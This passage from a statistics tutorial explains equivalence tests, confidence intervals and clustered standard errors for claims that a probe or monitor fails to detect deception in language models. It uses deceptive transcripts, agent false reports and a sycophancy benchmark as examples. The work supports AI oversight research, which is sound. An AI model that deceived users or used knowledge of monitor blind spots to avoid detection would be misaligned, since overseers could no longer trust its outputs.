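Equivalence tests began in pharmaceutical research, where regulators have long dealt with a related problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration starts from the benefit that the existing drug reliably has over placebo, and allows the new drug to lose only part of it, often up to half. A laboratory that wants to drop a probe from its monitoring could use the same procedure to test whether the monitor is worse without the probe by more than the margin, but it shouldn't use the same fraction. If the full monitor catches 61% of deceptive transcripts and random flagging catches 1%, half the benefit is 30 percentage points, or 60 of the 200 deceptive transcripts each month.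 Patients may accept a somewhat less effective drug in return for fewer side effects, but a small saving in computing is a poor reason to miss 60 deceptive transcripts a month.

The last resort is a conventional effect size. Psychologists commonly call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The textbook also mentions that some researchers recommend a floor of r = 0.1 for correlations, because weaker ones often arise for reasons of no theoretical interest. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, r = 0.1 is almost the same as d = 0.2, an AUROC of 0.56. These conventions have little to do with monitoring. With normal scores, even a medium signal catches only 3.4% of deceptive answers at 1% false alarms, while the signal that fires on 10% of lies has an AUROC that most people would call small. If a correlation holds up in deployment, a monitor can use it even if it has no theoretical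 interest.

### One limit or two

The margin extends 0.05 on both sides of 0.5 because a score can be informative in the wrong direction. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.30, honest answers outscore deceptive ones in 70% of pairs, and reversing the probe's sign gives an AUROC of 0.70. To claim that a score is not associated with deception, a researcher therefore has to rule out AUROCs below 0.45 as well as above 0.55. With only an upper limit, a perfect detector with its sign reversed would count as evidence of no association. The same applies to detection rates, where the researcher should also check how many deceptive answers score below the 1st percentile of honest ones.

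One limit is enough when the direction is fixed before the test, and the textbook recommends one-sided tests as more natural in many such cases. The laboratory with the reviewing budget is deciding whether to run a particular probe with high scores treated as alarms, so only a high detection rate would lead it to use the probe. A claim that a signal adds nothing to an existing monitor also needs only an upper limit on the gain.

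In practice, researchers cannot always flip a probe's sign. If a probe trained on one kind of lie points the wrong way on another, they need labelled examples of the new kind to discover this, and the direction may change again with the next kind. Noël's results on a score for test recognition suggest that this risk is real, since rewording some of the prompts turned the score's correlation with model size from strongly positive to strongly negative. Still, an AUROC of 0.30 on a large sample shows that the activations contain some information about the label. Researchers who make a one-sided claim should report any reversal they find rather than describe it as an absence of signal.

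### Three margins and their reasons

Several papers from 2026 used equivalence tests with stated margins, and their reasons differ more than the numbers do.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a language model the discharge notes of cancer patients and asked it who would die within 90 days. They tested whether showing the model five similar patients, with their outcomes, helped more than showing it five random ones. Their equivalence margin was 0.03 AUROC in either direction. Across 11 types of cancer, similar patients changed the AUROC by +0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.018, which is inside the margin. A stronger method for finding similar patients changed it by +0.021, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.033, which excludes zero and extends past the margin, so that result was a small difference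 rather than equivalence.

The researchers explain when they fixed the margin and how precise they expected the estimate to be, but not what a change of 0.03 would mean for a patient. Some of their other results suggest that it isn't negligible. Rewording the prompt, without any examples, moved the AUROC by 0.025, and they treat this as an important finding. They could have justified the margin better by pointing out that the study they were replicating had reported a gain of 0.071 for one cancer with its larger model, and that a margin of 0.03 would exclude even half of that. Their choice of AUROC was a good one. Showing the model similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034 but raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%, mostly because the model had been predicting death far too often and the examples made it do so less. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an accuracy of 83.6%, so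 accuracy would have been the wrong measure to set a margin on.

Carmichael also used a margin of 0.03, but in partial correlation, which measures how well a probe's ranking of tokens matches the model's loss on them after removing what output confidence and the size of the activations already explain. Carmichael tested whether small neural networks read more from the activations than linear probes do. The correlation varied by at most 0.015 across each model's three best layers, and Carmichael doubled this to get the margin. The difference between the two kinds of probe, averaged over ten models, fell within the margin.

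A margin of this sort shows that the choice of probe matters little more than the choice of layer. This helps someone set up an experiment, but it doesn't show that the difference is too small to matter. Here the margin is small compared with the effect Carmichael cares about. In the Pythia models, the correlation was about 0.10 where the signal had mostly disappeared and at least 0.21 elsewhere. The equivalence is less certain. The ten-model test used matching training settings for both kinds of probe. When Carmichael tuned the neural networks' settings, the networks beat the linear probes by more than 0.03 in six of seven models with a usable signal, and by 0.067 in one. The tuned networks still did not recover the signal in the models that had lost it.

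Partial correlation also doesn't directly measure how many errors a probe catches. In one comparison, the partial correlation was 0.255 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of more than five times the margin. Yet when each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 9.8% of all errors for Qwen and 9.7% for Llama. Random flagging may account for different shares of those catches in the two models, but the example suggests that a difference in correlation may not mean a difference in usefulness.

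The third margin comes from a robotics paper, *Making two action heads agree* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It studied a robot controller that plans each movement twice, once as joint angles and once as hand positions. When there are two good routes round an obstacle, the two plans may take different ones. The paper tested whether feeding the same random number to both halves of the controller makes the plans agree more often than chance. How far agreement can exceed chance depends on how varied the plans are. If both halves always go left, there is nothing to coordinate, and any effect will look tiny. Sun and colleagues therefore divided the effect by the capacity, a maximum calculated from the variety of the plans, and set the margin at 2% of it. Controls that should have had no effect gave up to 1.44% after allowing for sampling error, and the weakest mechanism the researchers counted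 as real gave 5.93%.

Of the three, this margin has the clearest link to known cases, because it separates a real mechanism from no mechanism, with both measured in the same units. Dividing by the capacity also keeps a collapsed controller from being mistaken for evidence of no effect. Researchers who study internal signals could similarly place a margin between the scores of random directions and those of the weakest probe known to be useful. The 2% margin is still a test of whether the shared number has any effect, and a safety team would need a further argument to establish whether that effect matters. The paper describes the margin as prespecified, although it justifies the figure with measured results.

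### When nobody fixed a margin in advance

Critics of equivalence tests object that margins are arbitrary. They also make a serious objection, that a researcher who has seen the interval can always choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. Zhan and colleagues fixed their margin before running the model on the test patients, but they had already seen development results for three cancers, which led them to expect an interval of about 0.02 either side of the estimate. They disclose this, but publishing the margin before collecting any data would have avoided the problem.

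A margin is less arbitrary when it comes from a worked budget, because a critic can change the 25 hours or the 200 transcripts and see how the margin changes. Testing against zero is also a choice, since it treats every effect above zero as worth finding, which few people who run monitors believe.

Researchers who did not fix a margin in time can report an exclusion bound, the smallest effect that the data rule out, and leave the margin to the reader. The usual bound is whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero effect. For the probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, that end is about 0.70, so the data exclude AUROCs above 0.70 and below 0.30. With 200 answers of each kind, the limits are about 0.60 and 0.40. The small study is enough for a reader who had already decided that only a probe above 0.70 would be worth running, but a reader who would run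 one at 0.60 needs the larger study.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as a judge of research proposals. One question was whether giving both versions the same facts would reduce the gap between their scores. Over 128 proposals, the gap shrank by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158), and Zhang and Yang report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more. They had registered their analyses beforehand but had not named a smallest effect of interest, so they call this figure an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence.

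The practice also exposes weak results. In the same study, a replication on 33 proposals gave an estimate of −0.082 with a p-value of 0.66, which many papers would report as no effect. The exclusion bound was 0.427 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang write in an appendix that this is larger than any smallest effect they could defend, and that readers should treat the result as inconclusive. Their main text still says that the replication "returned null".

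Like a margin, an exclusion bound is weak if it is on the wrong metric, so a study of a possible monitor should also report a bound on the detection rate. Suppose the researcher with 40 answers had set a threshold at 1% false alarms on a separate, larger set of honest answers, and the probe had caught none of the 20 deceptive ones. The data would exclude only detection rates above 14%, which is more than twice the 6% that would have made the probe worth running.

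## How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test consists mostly of comparing the 14% that a study can exclude with the 6% that would matter. The formal procedure also limits how often a researcher will wrongly declare a signal negligible. If the signal is at least as strong as the margin, this will happen at most 5% of the time. An ordinary significance test instead limits how often a researcher will report an effect that doesn't exist.

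### A problem with generic drugs

The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. Companies used to test for a difference, find no significant one, and add that the trial had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) explains why this doesn't work. Someone with a failed probe could easily make the same reasonable-sounding argument as the drug companies.

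In Schuirmann's example, differences of up to 20 units are harmless. A trial that measures a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passes because the difference is not significant. A second trial that measures the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails because the difference is significant, even though this trial provides much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. The approach's error rate can reach 9.6% in a trial with about 42 volunteers, and the worst case approaches 20% as trials grow. Many people assumed it was 5%, the level of the significance test. In very precise trials the error rate drops almost to zero, but only because the approach rejects nearly everything, including generics whose true difference is well inside the limit.

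Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended two one-sided tests, or TOST. The agency's current rule for generic drugs has the same form. It requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80% and 125%.

### The test step by step

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.53 on 60 deceptive and 60 honest answers, and the researcher has set a margin of 0.10 either side of 0.5. The hypotheses are the reverse of the usual ones:

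H₀: AUROC ≤ 0.40 or AUROC ≥ 0.60

H₁: 0.40 < AUROC < 0.60

The researcher tests each half of H₀ separately, by measuring how many standard errors lie between the estimate and each limit:

z_L = (0.53 − 0.40) / SE

z_U = (0.60 − 0.53) / SE

The standard error is 0.053, so z_L is 2.46 and z_U is 1.32. Both must be at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The two p-values are 0.007 and 0.093, and the larger one is the p-value of the whole test. The data rule out an AUROC of 0.40 or less but not one of 0.60 or more, so the researcher can't claim equivalence.

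TOST uses two tests at the 5% level without a correction because the researcher can claim equivalence only if both pass. A correction is usually needed when one pass would be enough to report, since either test could pass by luck. Suppose the true AUROC is exactly 0.60, the upper limit. The upper test passes 5% of the time, and requiring the lower test to pass as well can only reduce the chance of a false claim. The true AUROC can't be beyond both limits at once, so the error rate is at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger distinguishes it from the more common union-intersection method, where each test has to meet a stricter level. Similarly, a researcher who claims that all ten SAE features in a set are negligible needs no correction if every one passes, but a researcher who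 tests ten features and reports whichever ones pass does need one.

A confidence interval gives the same result. The condition z_L ≥ 1.645 is equivalent to 0.53 − 1.645 SE ≥ 0.40, and z_U ≥ 1.645 is equivalent to 0.53 + 1.645 SE ≤ 0.60. The left-hand sides of these two inequalities are the ends of the 90% interval, here 0.44 and 0.62, so TOST at the 5% level succeeds exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% beyond its own end.

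Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warned that not every 90% interval gives a test with a 5% error rate. The interval used here does because it leaves out 5% at each end. An interval that left out 1% at one end and 9% at the other would also have 90% coverage, but a test based on it could wrongly declare equivalence 9% of the time. Software that reports the shortest interval may leave out unequal amounts like this when the estimate's distribution is lopsided.

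An imprecise study can't pass. With 20 answers of each kind, the 90% interval extends 0.15 either side of the estimate, so it won't fit inside a margin of 0.10 even if the observed AUROC is exactly 0.50. Schuirmann wrote that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann objected that p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, neither of which rules out anything, would then combine into a significant 0.04.

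### The possible outcomes

The table shows the same AUROC of 0.53 in larger samples. It also includes a fourth study, with a stronger signal, to cover an effect beyond the margin.

| Examples per class | Observed AUROC | 90% interval | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.53 | 0.443 to 0.617 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.496 to 0.564 | Inconclusive | Equivalent |
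| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.521 to 0.539 | Equivalent, but different from 0.5 | Equivalent, but different from 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.62 | 0.588 to 0.652 | Beyond the margin | Different from 0.5, size unresolved |

With 60 examples per class, neither test is significant. The test against 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.57 and TOST gives 0.093, so the researcher can't conclude that the probe tracks deception or that it doesn't.

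With 400 per class, the test against 0.5 is still non-significant (p = 0.14), but TOST now gives p = 0.0003 at a margin of 0.10 and p = 0.16 at a margin of 0.05. The same data therefore support the claim that the AUROC is between 0.40 and 0.60, but not that it is between 0.45 and 0.55. The conclusion depends on the margin, which an abstract that mentions only "an equivalence test" leaves out.

With 5,000 examples per class, both tests give significant results. The AUROC is significantly above 0.5 (p ≈ 0.0000002) and also significantly within 0.05 of it (p = 0.0003). These results are compatible because the probe carries a little information about deception, but too little to raise the AUROC by 0.05. Under the power approach, the significant difference from 0.5 would have ruled out any claim of equivalence.

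In the last study, the whole interval lies above 0.55, so the researcher can claim that the signal exceeds the smaller margin. This is a minimum-effect test, which swaps the null and alternative hypotheses of an equivalence test. The interval excludes 0.5 but contains 0.60, so the researcher can claim that the signal differs from 0.5 but not that it falls below or exceeds the larger margin.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises against summarising a successful test as "no effect", or as two groups being "similar", because the test doesn't rule out effects smaller than the equivalence bounds. A defensible sentence for the second study would be "We reject AUROCs of 0.40 or less and of 0.60 or more (TOST, p = 0.0003)." A reader who would find an AUROC of 0.57 useful can then see that the test hasn't ruled it out.

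### When only a useful signal matters

A laboratory deciding whether to switch on an alarm needs only the upper test. The null hypothesis becomes AUROC ≥ 0.60, and the researcher rejects it if z_U reaches 1.645, or equivalently if the upper end of the 90% interval is below 0.60.

The study with 60 examples per class would still fail without the lower test, because it failed the upper one. Dropping the lower test helps mostly at the planning stage, by reducing the sample size needed. In an example from the textbook chapter, a one-sided test needs 70 people per group, while a two-sided test needs 88.

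Since a reversed signal passes the upper test too, the researcher may conclude only that high scores are not a useful alarm.

### Standard errors for AUROC

Everything so far depends on the standard error. The formula in the first section, for a signal that is pure noise, is a special case of one from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the general form. With A for the AUROC, n₁ positive examples and n₂ negative ones,

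SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms account for the dependence between the pairs that make up an AUROC. For example, a single deceptive answer with an unusually high score outscores the negative in every pair that includes it.

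Hanley and McNeil analyzed one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. The AUROC was 0.893, and calculating Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the ratings gave a standard error of 0.032. Researchers often use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) instead. At A = 0.5 both equal one third, and the standard error formula reduces to the one for pure noise.

The shortcut assumes that the scores have a fairly ordinary distribution. It can badly understate the standard error for a signal that gives deceptive answers either very high or very low scores and honest answers middling ones. With 37 deceptive and 295 honest transcripts, the numbers in the study of false reports by AI agents, such a signal has an AUROC of about 0.5 and a true standard error of 0.082, but the shortcut gives 0.050. At a margin of 0.10, a researcher who used the shortcut would declare the signal equivalent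 to chance, even though the correct interval, about 0.36 to 0.64, extends beyond the margin. The error is larger here because the classes are unbalanced. With 60 transcripts in each class, the shortcut gives 0.053 instead of 0.065.

A method by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) avoids the assumption. For each positive example, the researcher calculates the share of negatives that it outscores, and for each negative the share of positives that outscore it. If s₁² and s₂² are the variances of these two sets of shares,

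SE² = s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂

In the example of extreme scores, each deceptive transcript outscores either all of the honest ones or none of them. The variance s₁² is then 0.25, s₂² is zero, and the standard error is 0.082, the correct value. The *roctab* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, uses DeLong's method by default. The method can also compare two monitors scored on the same examples, because the researcher can subtract one monitor's shares from the other's before taking the variances. Claims about what a probe adds usually involve such a comparison.

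Software may also report more than one standard error. GraphPad's statistics package computes the p-value for a difference from 0.5 with a standard error that assumes the AUROC is 0.5. That assumption is right for a difference test, but the null value in an equivalence test is at the margin. At an AUROC of 0.60, the two standard errors differ by only 2 or 3%, so using the wrong one rarely changes the verdict unless the margin is wide.

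The bootstrap needs no formula. The researcher draws 37 transcripts with replacement from the 37 deceptive ones, does the same for the 295 honest ones, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% interval. This works for almost any metric, and if answers within a conversation are dependent, the researcher can resample whole conversations instead of single answers. But resampling only reuses existing examples, and with 10 or 20 positives the intervals tend to be too narrow. If the probe separates a small sample perfectly, every resample also gives an AUROC of 1, so the interval has no width. DeLong's formula also gives an interval with no width in this case.

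Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors" are also unreliable when the AUROC is close to 1. For the agent probe's AUROC of 0.979, the Hanley–McNeil interval ends at 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds of the AUROC and converting back gives about 0.925 to 0.994. This matters mainly for positive controls, since negative claims seldom involve values that high.

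### Correlations and detection rates

Some labels are graded, such as a harm score from 0 to 10, and researchers then report a correlation r between the signal and the score. The sampling distribution of r is lopsided unless the true correlation is near zero, so the usual method is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Suppose an SAE feature correlates at r = 0.04 with the harm scores of 200 answers, and the equivalence margin is ±0.10. The 90% confidence interval, calculated on the z scale and converted back to correlations, runs from −0.08 to 0.16. The result is inconclusive because the interval extends past 0.10. With 1,000 answers and the same correlation, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09, and TOST succeeds (p = 0.03).

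Fisher's formula assumes that the two quantities have a joint normal distribution. SAE features are far from normal, because most are zero on nearly every text. If the feature is active on 10 of the 1,000 answers, the correlation depends largely on the harm scores of those 10, but the formula uses a sample size of 1,000. A rank correlation is less sensitive to a few extreme values but doesn't solve this problem. Comparing the harm scores of those 10 answers with those of the other 990 is probably better, even though the interval will be wide.

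Detection rates are based on counts, so the researcher can use exact binomial probabilities. Suppose the laboratory with the reviewing budget, which needs a detection rate of 6% at 1% false alarms, finds that its probe catches 5 of 200 deceptive transcripts. If the true rate were 6%, the probe would catch 5 or fewer only 1.8% of the time. The researcher can therefore reject rates of 6% or more, and the exact upper limit is 5.2%. The normal approximation gives an upper limit of 4.3%, which is too low. The approximation fails completely when the probe catches nothing, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval excludes every rate above 0%, however few transcripts were tested.

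That calculation treats the threshold as known. In practice, the researcher estimates it from a sample of honest transcripts, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely. If the researcher uses the highest score among 100 honest transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 3%. The probe may then seem to catch almost nothing because the threshold is too high. The researcher can address this by setting the threshold on thousands of honest transcripts, which are usually easy to collect, or by bootstrapping both classes and resetting the threshold in every resample.

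### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods can give the probability that the AUROC lies inside the margin, which a confidence interval does not. The researcher first supplies a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible before the study, and combines it with the data to get the posterior distribution. The psychologist John Kruschke developed the region of practical equivalence (ROPE) procedure, in which the region is the same as the margin. The researcher finds the shortest range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior, and claims practical equivalence if that range lies entirely inside the region.

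With a flat prior and intervals of the same percentage, ROPE and TOST give the same verdict or very nearly so. They differ when the prior has content. Consider the AUROC of 0.53 with 60 examples per class and a margin of 0.10, where TOST was inconclusive:

- With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the AUROC is between 0.40 and 0.60 is about 90%.
- A sceptic whose prior is centred on 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gets 99%. The sceptic's 95% range runs from 0.44 to 0.59, which meets the ROPE criterion.
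- An optimist who expected an AUROC of around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, gets 76%.

The sceptic's success largely reflects the prior, which put 95% of the probability inside the margin before anyone had scored an answer. Using prior information can be legitimate, and if 50 similar probes have failed on similar models, ignoring them would be wasteful. But a researcher who uses such a prior to support a negative claim should report how much probability the prior alone put inside the margin, and whether the claim holds under a less favourable prior.

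A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. In the usual version, one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other spreads probability over a range of effects. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that the effect is zero. For the 60 examples per class, an alternative centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the same data give a factor of 3.4, because the wider alternative puts more probability on AUROCs such as 0.80 that the data contradict.

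This Bayes factor can disagree with TOST. With 5,000 examples per class and the first alternative, the Bayes factor is about 40,000 to 1 against an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while TOST supports equivalence at a margin of 0.05. Both results are right, because an AUROC of 0.53 is above 0.5 but below 0.55. Patra and Jha note more generally that a Bayes factor for an exact null doesn't show practical equivalence, and that an equivalence test doesn't show an effect of exactly zero.

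In another of their examples, the sample size moves the Bayes factor the other way. In a trial of a reading app with 100 pupils per group, users score 0.30 standard deviations higher. In a second trial, with 10,000 per group, they score 0.03 higher. The p-value is 0.034 in both. The Bayes factor is about 2.2 in favour of an effect in the small trial (2.6 with a narrower prior and 1.3 with a wider one), but about 3.7 in favour of no effect in the large trial. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. At a fixed p-value, a larger sample means a smaller observed effect, and an alternative hypothesis that gives weight to large effects predicts small ones less well.

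Researchers can use a Bayes factor to test the same question as TOST by comparing the hypothesis that the AUROC is inside the margin with the hypothesis that it is outside. The result still depends on the prior. For the 60 examples per class and a margin of 0.10, a prior that treats every AUROC from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives a Bayes factor of 36 to 1 in favour of "inside". A prior centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives 8 to 1. The first figure is high mainly because the uniform prior gives substantial weight to AUROCs far from 0.5, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which the data easily exclude.

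*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* criticizes the ROPE procedure for not specifying how wide the credible interval should be. Kruschke suggests 95%, while another Bayesian textbook offers 67%, 89% and 97% because prime numbers are easy to remember. The chapter gives two principled alternatives, which are to calculate how often the procedure leads to wrong claims or to publish the posterior and make no claim. Patra and Jha note that the posterior remains valid if researchers stop collecting data whenever they like, as Bayesians sometimes point out, but that decisions based on Bayes factors can then lose their low error rate.

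Bayesians object that a 5% error rate has little bearing on what anyone should do. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong, and that a coherent analysis of those consequences gives seriously different results from significance tests. The reviewing budget shows how the results can differ. A probe that caught none of 20 deceptive transcripts was inconclusive against the 6% margin. But if every detection rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate is now 1/22, or 4.5%. At that rate, the probe's catches would be worth 225 hours a month, but it would use 299.5. A laboratory that has to choose today should leave the probe off, even though it hasn't shown that the probe is useless.

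Lindley's argument is strong for a laboratory with its own loss function, but weaker for a published claim, because readers have different loss functions and priors and may rely on the claim for years. For published claims, a TOST result with its interval is probably the better default, and readers can combine the interval with their own priors.

### One confirmed null in a sycophancy benchmark

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user pushes back. The paper audits SycEval, a benchmark that presents a scripted user objection and records whether the model abandons its answer. Every objection contains an instruction to reply concisely. The researchers moved that instruction, word for word, from the objection to the original question. If the benchmark measures only sycophancy,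 the move should not change the results.

The intervention reduced caving by 5.1 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B (191 questions, p = 0.0025) and increased it by 0.7 points in Qwen3-4B (196 questions, p = 0.49). Gupta and colleagues had a rule against reporting a null result on a non-significant p-value alone, so for Qwen3-4B they also ran an equivalence test (TOST) and calculated a Bayes factor. With a margin of 4.5 points, set beforehand, TOST gave p = 0.0415, and the Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect.

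They call this their only confirmed null. Two other candidates came from tests of whether adding a named answer to the objection still matters when the objection already names one. Their Bayes factors were 2.64 and 3.95, on 39 and 28 effective examples. They describe the first result as inconclusive and say only that the second favours the null. A fourth candidate, Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, had an estimate of −7.8 points, which they report as unresolved.

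The null is confirmed more narrowly than the Bayes factor suggests. The TOST result implies a 90% interval of roughly −2.9 to 4.3 points, so the same data would have been inconclusive with a margin of 4 points. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why they chose 4.5, but it is smaller than the 5.1-point effect on the other model, so the test can exclude an effect of that size. Their other margins, which range up to 15.2 points, are harder to defend. They attribute the 15.2-point margin to a smaller pool of questions. A margin that widens when there are fewer data measures the study's precision, so a result inside it doesn't show whether the effect matters.

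The paper doesn't state the prior behind its Bayes factors. A popular default, a Cauchy distribution that puts half its weight on effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations (here about 22 percentage points), would give a factor very close to the reported 11.89. If the paper used that prior, the Bayes factor shows that the data fit zero better than they fit a hypothesis under which very large shifts were likely, which is weak evidence about a margin of 4.5 points. Halving the width of the prior would cut the factor to about 6, and doubling it would raise it to about 24. TOST would give 0.0415 regardless of the prior.

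Gupta and colleagues also make an easy mistake in interpreting TOST. For a third model, Qwen2.5-3B, moving a similar instruction on 36 multiple-choice questions raised caving by 19.0 points, and they write that TOST "rejects equivalence". TOST can only reject a large effect or fail to reject one, and here it failed to reject one. Showing that the effect exceeds 4.5 points would take a minimum-effect test. That test would fail too, because the p-value against zero was 0.046, which implies a 90% interval that starts at about 3 points.

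The null is confirmed for only one wording of the user's objection. When the objection also named an answer, moving the same instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 4.8 points (p = 0.26). That estimate is itself outside the margin, so the researchers have no grounds to claim that the instruction's position is harmless for this wording.

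## Examples that are not independent

Every standard error so far assumes that the examples are independent. Researchers who study deception usually write a few scenarios, such as a car dealer hiding a fault, and have a model answer each one many times. Suppose the 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers came from 20 scenarios, with 20 answers each. Answers to the same scenario share a topic and much of their vocabulary, both of which affect a probe's scores. If the probe gives one answer about the car an unusually high score, it will probably give the other 19 high scores too. The twentieth answer about the car therefore adds less information than an answer to a new scenario would.

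### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here n is the total number of examples, m is the number in each cluster (a group of related examples, such as the answers to one scenario), and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. The formula comes from the variance of a cluster's average score. If each score has variance σ², the variance of the sum of m scores is the total of m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²/m multiplied by the design effect.

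With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 answers give as much information as about 83 independent ones. The true standard error is √4.8, or 2.2, times what the usual formula gives. The equivalent number of independent answers would be 400 if ρ were 0 and 20 if ρ were 1.

Collecting more answers to the same scenarios barely helps. With 100 answers to each of the 20 scenarios, the researcher has 2,000 answers that are equivalent to 96 independent ones, and no number of answers can raise that total above 20/0.2 = 100. Spreading the original 400 answers over 100 scenarios would make them equivalent to 250 independent ones.

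Ignoring clusters makes the confidence interval too narrow, which leads to false discoveries in a test for a difference. In an equivalence test, it leads to false claims that an effect is negligible, because the narrow interval fits inside the margin too easily. Suppose the true AUROC is exactly 0.60 and the margin is 0.10 either side of 0.5. A researcher who treats the 400 answers as independent will wrongly conclude that the probe's AUROC is negligibly different from chance about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

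That figure assumes that ten scenarios produced only deceptive answers and the other ten only honest ones. If every scenario produced both, anything that raises scores in the car dealer scenario raises them for deceptive and honest answers alike, and much of the effect cancels out. With ρ = 0.2 and a probe that works equally well in every scenario, the true standard error would be about 11% smaller than the usual formula gives. (Matched pairs can also distort the chance level.) If the probe works in some scenarios but points the wrong way in others, the standard error rises again. The relevant ρ is therefore the correlation between the examples' contributions to the metric, which can differ from the correlation between their raw scores.

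### Where clusters come from

Examples in probe studies often cluster by scenario or by prompt template. Forty questions inserted into one template share its wording, and in Noël's study of test recognition, the template's wording mattered far more than the number of items.

Repeated samples are easy to mistake for new data. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the raw count.

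Tokens from one answer are usually even more alike, because the activations at each token reflect much of the same preceding text. A study with 50 answers of 200 tokens each has 10,000 token scores, but only 50 labels if each label applies to a whole answer. The steps of an agent's task are related in the same way.

Finally, many studies rely on a handful of models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Thousands of answers from three such models give little evidence about whether the signal would be absent in a fourth. For this reason, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) resamples whole models, rather than individual model-image pairs, when it calculates bootstrap intervals for image models.

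The right unit of analysis depends on which cases the claim covers. If a researcher claims only that a probe fails on these 20 scenarios, the scenarios are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from variation in the answers to them. If a laboratory wants to know whether the probe will fail on next month's transcripts, it needs to treat the scenarios as a sample of 20.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling

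Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluations. Miller treats an evaluation's questions as a sample from a much larger unseen population, and, where questions come in groups, treats the groups as the independent draws. If s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average, the clustered standard error is given by

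SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c [Σ_i (s_ic − s̄)]²

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one cluster before squaring, so a cluster adds a lot when its deviations all have the same sign and little when they mostly cancel. The formula needs no estimate of ρ because these squared sums already include the correlations in the data.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Under the design effect formula, the last two ratios imply a ρ of about 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H, so the 0.2 in the example is not especially pessimistic.

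When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. Repetition reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers but not the variation between questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repetition reduces the variance by only two-thirds.

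The same method works for AUROC, using the shares in DeLong's formula. The researcher subtracts the AUROC from every share, divides by n₁ for deceptive answers and n₂ for honest ones, adds the results within each scenario, and sums the squares of those totals.

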